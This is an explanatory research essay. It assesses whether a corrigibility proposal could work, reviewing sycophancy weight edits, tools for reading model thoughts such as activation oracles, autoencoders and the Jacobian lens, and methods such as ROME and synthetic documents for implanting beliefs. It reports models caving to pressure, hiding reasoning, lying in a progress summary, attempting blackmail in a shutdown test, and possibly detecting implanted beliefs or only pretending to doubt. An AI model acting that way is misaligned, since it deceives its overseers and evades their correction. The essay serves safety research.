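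On new questions, the edit reduced the rate at which Llama gave in from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent. It also worked on kinds of pressure that the team hadn't used to choose the weights. When users challenged an answer that Llama had already given, the rate fell from 84.7 to 48.6 per cent. The edit mostly kept scores on general tests within a few points of the originals. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect, and a steering vector for sycophancy lowered Llama's rate on new questions only to 55.0 per cent.

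This behaviour is well located by the usual tests. But the same edit also made the models less responsive to good evidence, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. The table shows how much a claim increased the model's log-odds for the claimed answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
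|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

If Llama initially gave the right answer a probability of 5 per cent, a shift of 5.91 would raise it to about 95 per cent, while the shift of 2.95 after the edit would raise it to only about 50 per cent. The edit didn't make either Llama or Qwen much better at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. In Llama, it reduced the influence of a user's correct claims by half, but that of wrong claims by only 35 per cent. The result was better in Qwen, where the influence of correct claims fell by 30 per cent and that of wrong claims by 42 per cent.

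The team then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompt. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 30.2 per cent in Qwen and 38.8 per cent in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. For comparison, when the team repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, the sets shared 69.9 per cent of their weights in Qwen and 84.7 per cent in Llama. A selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1 per cent with the sycophancy set.

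The overlap of roughly a third is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but it is less than half the overlap between two selections for the same behaviour. The two habits use some of the same weights but may still be partly separable. Researchers could test this by removing only the weights that the selections don't share. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the habits will probably take further training.

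Ruthenis wants to strengthen deference to people, but this experiment weakened it, so it doesn't show what strengthening would do. If the same weights support both habits, though, an edit that makes an AI readier to accept correction could also make it easier to mislead. It might defer more to mistaken reviewers, or to a message falsely attributed to an expert. The models in these tests judged claims by how reliable the source appeared, whereas Ruthenis needs an AI that gives special weight to one feedback channel.

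In-context updating may also be the wrong habit to strengthen. It changes what a model believes, but a corrigible AI has to accept a shutdown even when it still believes its plan is right. An AI that gives way only when persuaded runs into the problem of fully updated deference again. Complying while disagreeing might depend on different weights. The edit had no consistent effect on whether the models flattered users' work or endorsed their moral views, so behaviours that look like deference may have different causes.

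## Can a model's thoughts be translated well enough for people to judge them?

People can't usefully correct reasoning they have misread. In Ruthenis's design, they have to translate the AI's first few thought summaries by hand.

Suppose the hospital AI's first plan for getting feedback is to send the manager a list of proposed savings, and the list doesn't mention the staff who sleep in the unused wards. The AI may not have noticed them, or it may have left them out because it expects the manager to object. The list would be the same in both cases, so a useful translation has to include the AI's reasons as well as its plan.

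### A translator that tells people what they would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, explains why such a translator is hard to train. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but nobody could see it in the footage.

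Researchers could train a second network, a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Are the people safe?" They would have to train it on cases where people can judge the answer. A direct translator, which reports what the model represents, would do well on those cases, but so would a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only when the footage would fool people, which is when people most need an honest reporter.

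Mistakes in the training labels make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because the footage is misleading. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator. Even if the labels were perfect, both would match all 1,000, and training could still produce the simulator if it were simpler to learn.

One proposed fix rewards reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, since a person who can't see what is happening would often give the same answer. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without revealing what the model knows. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage, so its answers vary as required.

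Ruthenis's feedback process could have the same problem. If people approve the AI's explanations because they seem right, their approvals are the kind of labels that reward a human simulator.

### What a model writes while it reasons

The easiest record of a model's thoughts to obtain is the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is already in words and becomes input for what the model writes next. But the usefulness of this reasoning can vary between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was less monitorable than that of earlier models, meaning that observers could learn less from it about what the model was doing.

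Models can also reason without writing their reasoning down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the researchers could read "nine" in its activations and, in later layers, "seven".

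In another test, researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as low food costs over animal welfare. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in its activations, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model still argued for the option. A reader who saw only those arguments would have taken them for the model's reasons.

These are short calculations and forced answers, so they don't show that a model could hide a long plan. In the same study, disrupting the model's silent reasoning harmed its maths much less when it could write out the steps. So written reasoning is probably most informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve silently.

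### Asking a second model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it was going to read, with a small set of added weights. The prompt has a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

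h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula scales v to the length of h. The team trained the oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models whose secrets they already knew. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B produced hints about a secret word but never the word itself. An oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best rival method that looked inside the network. For a version of Llama 3.3 70B following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. In one of the three tests of this kind, an oracle did worse than a simple prompting method, such as getting the model to complete "The secret is...".

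An oracle might also reconstruct the text behind an activation and answer from that, which would add nothing for people who can already read the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The open models themselves could answer over 80 per cent of such questions, but they did badly on reworded yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented in the activations.

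The test closest to Ruthenis's problem used models trained to give harmful advice on one subject, such as risky investments. An investigating AI that relied on the oracle scored an average of 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject but not noticing that something was wrong with the model. A higher score may not have been possible, because these models mostly behaved well on other subjects.

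The oracles often guess wrongly, and they don't express doubt because they were never trained to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness as problems, and proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an activation may contain a concept that the oracle can't describe. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't planning any.

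### Translating an activation into words and back

A natural language autoencoder seems to avoid the need for human labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded the first network when the second rebuilt the activation accurately. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, where always guessing the average activation would capture none.

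A reconstruction can be accurate even when the description is false, because the two networks could develop a private code. Training also begins with descriptions written by Claude, which sees the text but not the activation. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those first descriptions matter by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B. One started from ordinary descriptions and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. The table compares them before and after the reconstruction training. Another Claude model judged which claims were true of the text.

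| First descriptions | Reconstruction, before | Reconstruction, after | True claims, before | True claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although over 99 per cent of the second version's claims were false. In the ordinary version, training improved the reconstruction but made the descriptions less accurate. One likely reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

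Reconstruction training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters ended every starting description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the training. It was always the same, so it carried no information about the activation. False claims that vary with the text can carry such information, so they are more likely to survive.

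The experiment used a small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text's general theme were true 64 per cent of the time, but its claims about particular people or things were true only 28 per cent of the time, and its claims about details 24 per cent. People judging a plan need the details, because "a message to the manager about wards" could describe either an honest request or an attempt to mislead.

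### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something more limited, the individual words that a model is ready to say even if it never says them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer l would affect the network's last layer. Write h(l, t) for the activation at layer l and token t. The lens for that layer is the average

J(l) = E[ ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ],

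taken over a thousand texts and over every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by J(l), and then by the weights that the network normally uses to choose its next word, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever "spider" happens to do in one text.

Each word therefore has a direction in the activations. The team uses the name "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The words make sense only in the layers from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

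The researchers tested whether the model uses these words by swapping them. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed one unspoken step, the swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

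The team also located these unspoken steps with probes instead of the lens, and split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space contents fixed. A model therefore relies heavily on the J-space when it combines facts silently.

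The J-space doesn't contain everything that influences the model. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed which language it named and which famous author it suggested, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised bad habit could also bypass the J-space. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

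The lens also doesn't show how the words fit together. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Just before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. Someone who saw only those words could easily have thought the model was planning blackmail, when it was an option the model would reject.

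Other words in the J-space, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that the model suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed those words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The words revealed something that affected the model's behaviour, but nobody could have predicted how much from the lens alone.

### Asking the model what it notices

A model might instead translate its own thoughts. To test this, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations, tell the model that somebody may have planted a thought, and ask it to report anything it detects. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported in 2025 that models can sometimes detect such a change and name the concept.

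Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test using the J-space. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it later reported a thought about lightning but didn't mention lightning elsewhere in its reply. It named the added concept in most trials. When they instead added vectors for the same concepts with the J-space part removed, the model rarely reported the concepts, even at several times the strength.

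They also identified a small group of attention heads, 1 per cent of those in the relevant layers, that pass J-space contents from one token to another. Switching these heads off reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. The model's reports therefore depend on its internal state, at least for single planted words.

That is still far from explaining a plan. When the researchers planted no concept but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" was in the J-space at the time, so this wasn't a random guess, but the model would still name a planted concept when there was none.

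Asking a model a question can also change what it represents. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model could answer. Likewise, if people ask an AI why it made a plan, it may answer from information it retrieved in response to the question, and that information may not be what produced the plan.

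Training a model's reports can change its behaviour too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They tested it without interruptions on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the ethical words that the training had added to its J-space raised the score to 0.22.

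This is encouraging for Ruthenis, who wants an AI to reason better as it learns to explain itself. But if the people giving feedback reward explanations that only sound good, they might also make its reasoning worse.

### Is there a ready-made thought summary?

Activation oracles and autoencoders use separate networks to describe a model's thoughts, and the model itself never uses the descriptions. Ruthenis instead assumes a thought summary that the AI both makes and uses.

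Written reasoning comes closer to a translation of the model's thoughts, since the model produces it and then uses it as input. It also preserves the order of the steps, which people need to see how a plan developed. But it is a part of the model's reasoning rather than a compressed record of the whole, and the model may do other parts without writing them down.

The J-space has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Many parts of the network use it, and its contents are already close to words, which supports Ruthenis's hope that a model's summaries would be easier to read than its raw activations. However, it holds what is active at one token and doesn't record how the model got there. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point.

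A model can use information from earlier tokens, so it might assemble a history from many such moments. Nobody has shown that it does this automatically or keeps the result in one place. Ruthenis's wrapper would therefore have to collect the written reasoning and the J-space contents from many tokens and combine them into a summary. This extra step could add further errors to the translation.

### Checking a translation when nobody knows the truth

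Researchers can test a translator on secrets planted in a model, but a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe rather than what the model thinks, could pass any test where people already know the answer. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that each model they tested had learned only a few narrow habits, unlike a model after ordinary training.

Researchers can also check descriptions of a model's thoughts by varying the situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether a model believed it was being tested, so they compared test conversations with real ones and rewrote some tests to be more realistic. Their autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often in the test conversations and less often after the rewriting, as they should if they are informative. As a simpler precaution, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*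 (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options in case the oracle tends to choose whichever comes last.

A translation can also point to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which they found more likely to be true.

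The most demanding check is to edit the translated thought and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The same team edited a description of a planned rhyme so that "rabbit" became "mouse", converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Such a success suggests that the thought affects the model's behaviour, but the translation may still omit other things that affect it.

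People could combine these checks on the hospital AI. In some runs, they could tell it that the manager knows about the sleeping staff, and in others that the manager doesn't. If it leaves the staff out only when the manager wouldn't notice, it is probably hiding something. They could also suppress any sign that it expects an objection and see whether the list changes.

These checks require many runs and a specific suspicion to test. Ruthenis's proposal requires people to judge the first few translations correctly, including any that contain a trick nobody has thought of, so an average success rate of 50 or 70 per cent offers little protection.

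## Can a new belief be written into a model's weights?

Translating an AI's plans would achieve little for Ruthenis unless the AI also doubted them, so his edit has to make the model believe that its own reasoning is probably unsound. Researchers have two main ways to give a language model a belief it didn't learn in its original training. They can calculate a change to the weights of particular layers, or train the model on thousands of documents that treat the belief as true. They have mostly tried both methods on facts about the world, such as where a building stands or how hot an oven should be.

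### Where a model recalls a fact

The best-known method of the first kind is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a search, before any editing, for the activations that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) relies on to recall facts. The researchers applied activation patching to 1,000 facts that the model knew. Scrambling the subjects' names cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the original activations just before the answer raised the probability again, as expected. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also raised it, which was a new finding. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward parts of those layers.

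Meng and colleagues inferred that a middle feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. The layer's first matrix turns the residual stream into a list of neuron activations, k, which serves as a key because it identifies the subject. The second matrix, W, turns the key into an output, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If k identifies the Space Needle, Wk encodes the model's information about it, including that it is in Seattle. To change the stored location to Paris, ROME edits W so that the same key produces a different output, v.

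### The rank-one edit

Many different changes to W would make k return v. ROME picks the one that least disturbs everything else the layer has stored. Suppose the stored keys are the columns of a matrix K and the matching outputs are the columns of a matrix V. Assume that training has already chosen W to minimise the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ,

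where the raised T swaps rows and columns. The edited matrix W′ should minimise the same error, but with the extra condition that W′k = v. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for adding a condition to a minimisation, introduces an unknown vector Λ:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. That leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition W′k = v then determines Λ, and the result is

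W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The correction, v − Wk, is the difference between the output the researchers want and the layer's current output. C records how strongly the neurons activate, individually and together, in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from activation patterns that are common in ordinary text. Dividing by the number kᵀC⁻¹k scales the change so that the edited layer outputs exactly v when given k. The change to W is called "rank one" because it is a column multiplied by a row.

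ROME gets the key by running the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averaging the activations. It gets the value by searching, with gradient descent, for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

### How an edit leaks

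A layer with two neurons is enough to show the side effects. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. Suppose we want the key k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1) instead. The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the divisor is 1. The change to W has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to k. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which is similar to k, used to return (0.8, 0.6) and now returns (0, 1.4). In general, the edit changes the output for any other key q by

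(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This is the original correction multiplied by a measure of how similar q is to k. For q = (0.8, 0.6), the measure is 0.8, so q receives 80 per cent of the correction meant for k.

C can reduce the leak. Suppose ordinary text produces the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. The common key then receives only 19 per cent of the correction, but the edit badly disrupts (0, 1), which it previously left unchanged. A stricter edit that forbids any change to the common key's output would disrupt (0, 1) even more. The table shows what each key returns.

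| Key | Before editing | All keys equally common | (0.8, 0.6) common | (0.8, 0.6) fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) | (1.33, −0.33) |

A real layer has thousands of neurons, so an edit can far more easily avoid the keys that matter. In tests on facts, ROME's leaks were small. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each giving a subject a false property, and checked whether the model then assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It did for almost all of the edited statements and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the model still assigned the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.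 Ordinary training on one layer reduced that figure to 40.4 per cent. After an edit that made Pierre Curie a medical researcher, ROME left the physicist Robert Millikan in his original field, while three of the other methods moved him to biology or medicine.

When an edit targets a fact, any leak to other keys is an error, but an edit to the validity prior has to spread to other keys, because the AI should doubt plans that nobody thought of when making the edit. ROME would spread the doubt according to how similar the keys are in one layer. Researchers don't choose that similarity, and it may not match any that people would recognise between two pieces of reasoning.

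### Editing without knowing where the belief was

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the results of tracing a fact don't predict which layer is the best place to edit it, so ROME's success doesn't confirm that tracing had found where the model stores each fact. Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any of the middle layers might be able to store a given fact equally well, which could explain this result. If so, an edit could succeed in a layer that had no part in storing the original fact.

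This is partly good news for Ruthenis, because researchers might be able to write self-doubt into a model without first finding the source of its confidence. But a successful edit wouldn't be evidence that they had found the source, and the source might still be there.

The method needs a key. For facts, ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject's name. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies the method to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. An AI can plan how to cut a hospital's electricity bill without using any phrase such as "my reasoning", so an edit that takes its key from those words might change only what the AI says when somebody asks about its reasoning.

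### From one edit to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from some of the same researchers, inserts many at once. It collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the corrections they need as the columns of a matrix R. Minimising the combined error on old and new facts gives the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

which MEMIT spreads over several middle layers. Unlike ROME, it doesn't force each new key to return exactly the desired value, so it can trade a little accuracy on the new facts for less damage to the old ones.

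AlphaEdit, a later method, protects the old facts more strongly. It restricts the edit to the null space of the protected keys, which is the set of directions those keys don't use. If a matrix P removes every other direction, then PK = 0, so the change ΔP has no effect on any protected key. The last column of the table applies this idea to a single protected key.

AlphaEdit's protection suits a new fact about the Space Needle, because few other texts produce the same key, but it would work against the validity prior. A doubt that applies to every plan needs a key that all plans share. That key would be among the most common in ordinary reasoning, so AlphaEdit would protect it from change. Researchers could remove the protection, but the edit could then disrupt the reasoning they want to keep.

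Repeated editing does further damage. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, report that MEMIT and similar methods degrade severely as edits accumulate, especially beyond tens of thousands. They explain that the selected weights can hold only so many new facts, and that each change interferes a little with what the model could already do. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts some unrelated output by 1 per cent of the size of a normal correction. The shifts would add up to about 32 per cent of a correction (0.01 × √1,000) if they pointed in random directions, but to ten whole corrections if they all pointed the same way.

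This problem could affect the validity prior even though it is only one belief. Feedback is supposed to change the AI's confidence in one kind of reasoning after another, and if each change were a weight edit, the edits would accumulate for as long as people used the AI.

Wan and colleagues avoid the build-up by leaving the original weights unchanged. They add one neuron to the model and train a second network to generate new weights for that neuron for each question. To detect whether a question concerns an edited fact, they train another small network to sort the edited questions into ten randomly assigned categories. Its output strongly favours one category only for questions similar to those it was trained on. When the output is spread evenly across the categories, the system classes the question as unrelated and sets the extra neuron to zero. In tests with up to 10,000 edits on three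 models, the method scored higher than competing methods on a combined measure of accuracy, handling of reworded questions and leaving other answers unchanged.

However, this design would turn off a self-doubt edit whenever the input is unfamiliar, even though Ruthenis wants the AI to be most doubtful about unfamiliar reasoning.

Length is another obstacle. Ruthenis would write both the doubt and a description of the feedback arrangement into the model, but methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit work best on short facts. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on making Llama 3 8B give long, free-form answers, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a target text on a scale from 0 to 100. The unedited model scored 20.1. MEMIT raised that only to 25.0, and AlphaEdit to 21.4. Fu and colleagues attribute the small gains to the methods' reliance on a single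 position in the text, which can't hold all the information in a long answer.

Their remedy divides the target answer into overlapping windows and makes an edit for each. The windows advance in smaller steps through passages where the unedited model's next-word predictions are uncertain, since these passages are harder to edit and usually contain the names, dates and other details. Added to MEMIT, this method raised the score to 91.6, though the score fell to 80.3 when the questions were reworded. On another set of facts, rewording cut the score from 95.1 to 44.9, so a model can learn to reproduce a long answer almost perfectly in reply to one question and still fail to give it when the question is reworded.

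### When an edited fact has no consequences

A belief about reasoning would be of little use if the model could only recite it. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers follow from edited facts. For example, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, a question might ask who the prime minister is married to. Edited models usually recalled the new fact but did badly on questions that depended on it.

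Editing a fact may not change its reverse. Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical beliefs. Fu and colleagues report high scores on MQuAKE data, but they measured how well the edited model reproduced target answers. Those scores aren't evidence that the model worked out the consequences of the edit.

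Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested consequences more broadly in *Believe It or Not*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these tasks mentions the false belief, but a model that holds it should respond differently to each.

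AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one aspect of a belief without producing a coherent belief overall. Part of the trouble was the format. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant detailed stories, but they had to break each one into short statements that AlphaEdit could process. If a statement was too short, the model couldn't connect it to the others, and if it was too long, the key picked up the surrounding words as well as the subject. Rewriting each statement in many more ways didn't reliably help.

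### Training on documents that assume the belief

Synthetic document finetuning did best in those tests, and it doesn't involve locating the belief in the model. Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false belief is true. They had a language model use this description to invent types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, come up with ideas for particular documents, and then write and revise them. They trained Llama to predict the next token, as in its original training, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, and those for one belief cost about $80 to generate.

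Varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of a single description when the researchers tested the belief's consequences, but only about as well when they asked about the belief directly. For most false beliefs, the effect appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

The team implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had nothing to unlearn. Others contradicted recent events, specialist knowledge or basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained models usually applied the false facts in the oven code and similar tasks. Models that were given the false fact in their prompt did too, but the two kinds of model responded differently when challenged.

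In one challenge, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, Claude argued against the belief over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the belief, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude instead. Longer reasoning also made little difference. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3 32B switched between the false view and the true one in at most 10 per cent of cases, even when told to look for contradictions.

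Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. These beliefs also depended more on how many different documents the model was trained on. With the total amount of training held constant, cutting the documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief in one such falsehood from 80 to 50 per cent. The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false fact was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests.

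Slocum and colleagues also found that ordinary truth probes mostly classified the model's representations of the false facts as true. The team then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained stricter probes to tell the false ones from real knowledge. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five that contradicted recent events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact, because the probes may have picked up the style of the synthetic documents. But a capable AI might use the same clues to work out which of its beliefs had been implanted.

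Direct weight edits can leave clues too. ROME's change is rank-one (a column multiplied by a row), which makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

Knowing about the method didn't protect models from it. It worked just as well on a model first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic documents. Labelling every document as false weakened only the most implausible beliefs. But when the training told the model to pretend that the falsehood was true, the model didn't hold the belief in ordinary use. An AI that treated its training documents as a role to play might therefore keep its old confidence and only pretend to have the doubt they were meant to instill.

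The size of the weight change doesn't seem to explain why training on documents worked better than direct edits. Most runs applied a rank-64 update to each matrix they changed. Rank-one updates did much worse after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. A rank-one update can therefore produce a deep belief, at least if the update comes from training. ROME's formula also produces a rank-one update, but computes it from a single key and value, without any test of what the belief implies elsewhere.

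### A belief that people could switch on and off

Synthetic documents require a new round of training for each belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to adopt any fact placed in a special section of its prompt. Each training document came after a statement of the false fact it assumed. They then gave the model facts it had never seen and counted how often its answers relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

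The share of such answers rose from 9 per cent in the original Qwen3 8B to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The low starting figure exaggerates the change, because the original model often answered in line with the fact but said where it had come from. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. Still, the trained model seemed to treat them as more than instructions. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model's activations when it processed a false fact. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

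This approach has an advantage for Ruthenis. A doubt implanted by documents may be too hard to remove, because a person telling the AI that its reasoning is sound is in much the same position as Claude arguing against the cake belief. If the doubt were in the prompt, people could revise it after each review, for instance by adding that they had approved the AI's way of checking who uses a ward. The weights would only have to make the AI believe what it read in the prompt.

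Putting the doubt in a dedicated part of the prompt would give human feedback its own channel, but the model would hold the belief less firmly. When a user told the model twice that it was wrong, a model given a fact in its prompt abandoned it more readily than a model trained only on documents about that fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make the belief firmer by rewarding answers that acted on the fact without naming its source. This helped under repeated challenge, though the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. Anyone who gained control of that part of the prompt, including the AI itself, could also remove the doubt.

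### Is self-doubt like a fact about cakes?

Researchers have implanted beliefs about a model's own behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3.5 27B facts meant to make it add a particular marker to its answers. The recipe started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 document ideas. However, a model can learn a visible habit like adding a marker without assessing its own reasoning.

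Sutradhar and Roger tried using the prompt to change whether a model thought it was in a test, but the special section didn't clearly work better than ordinary instructions. They don't claim that the model believed the statements about its own situation, because it might only have been going along with them. Researchers can test a belief about cakes by looking for consequences that nobody mentioned to the model. The most obvious consequence of a model believing that its reasoning is probably unsound is that it asks for help, but an obedient model with no doubts might also do that.

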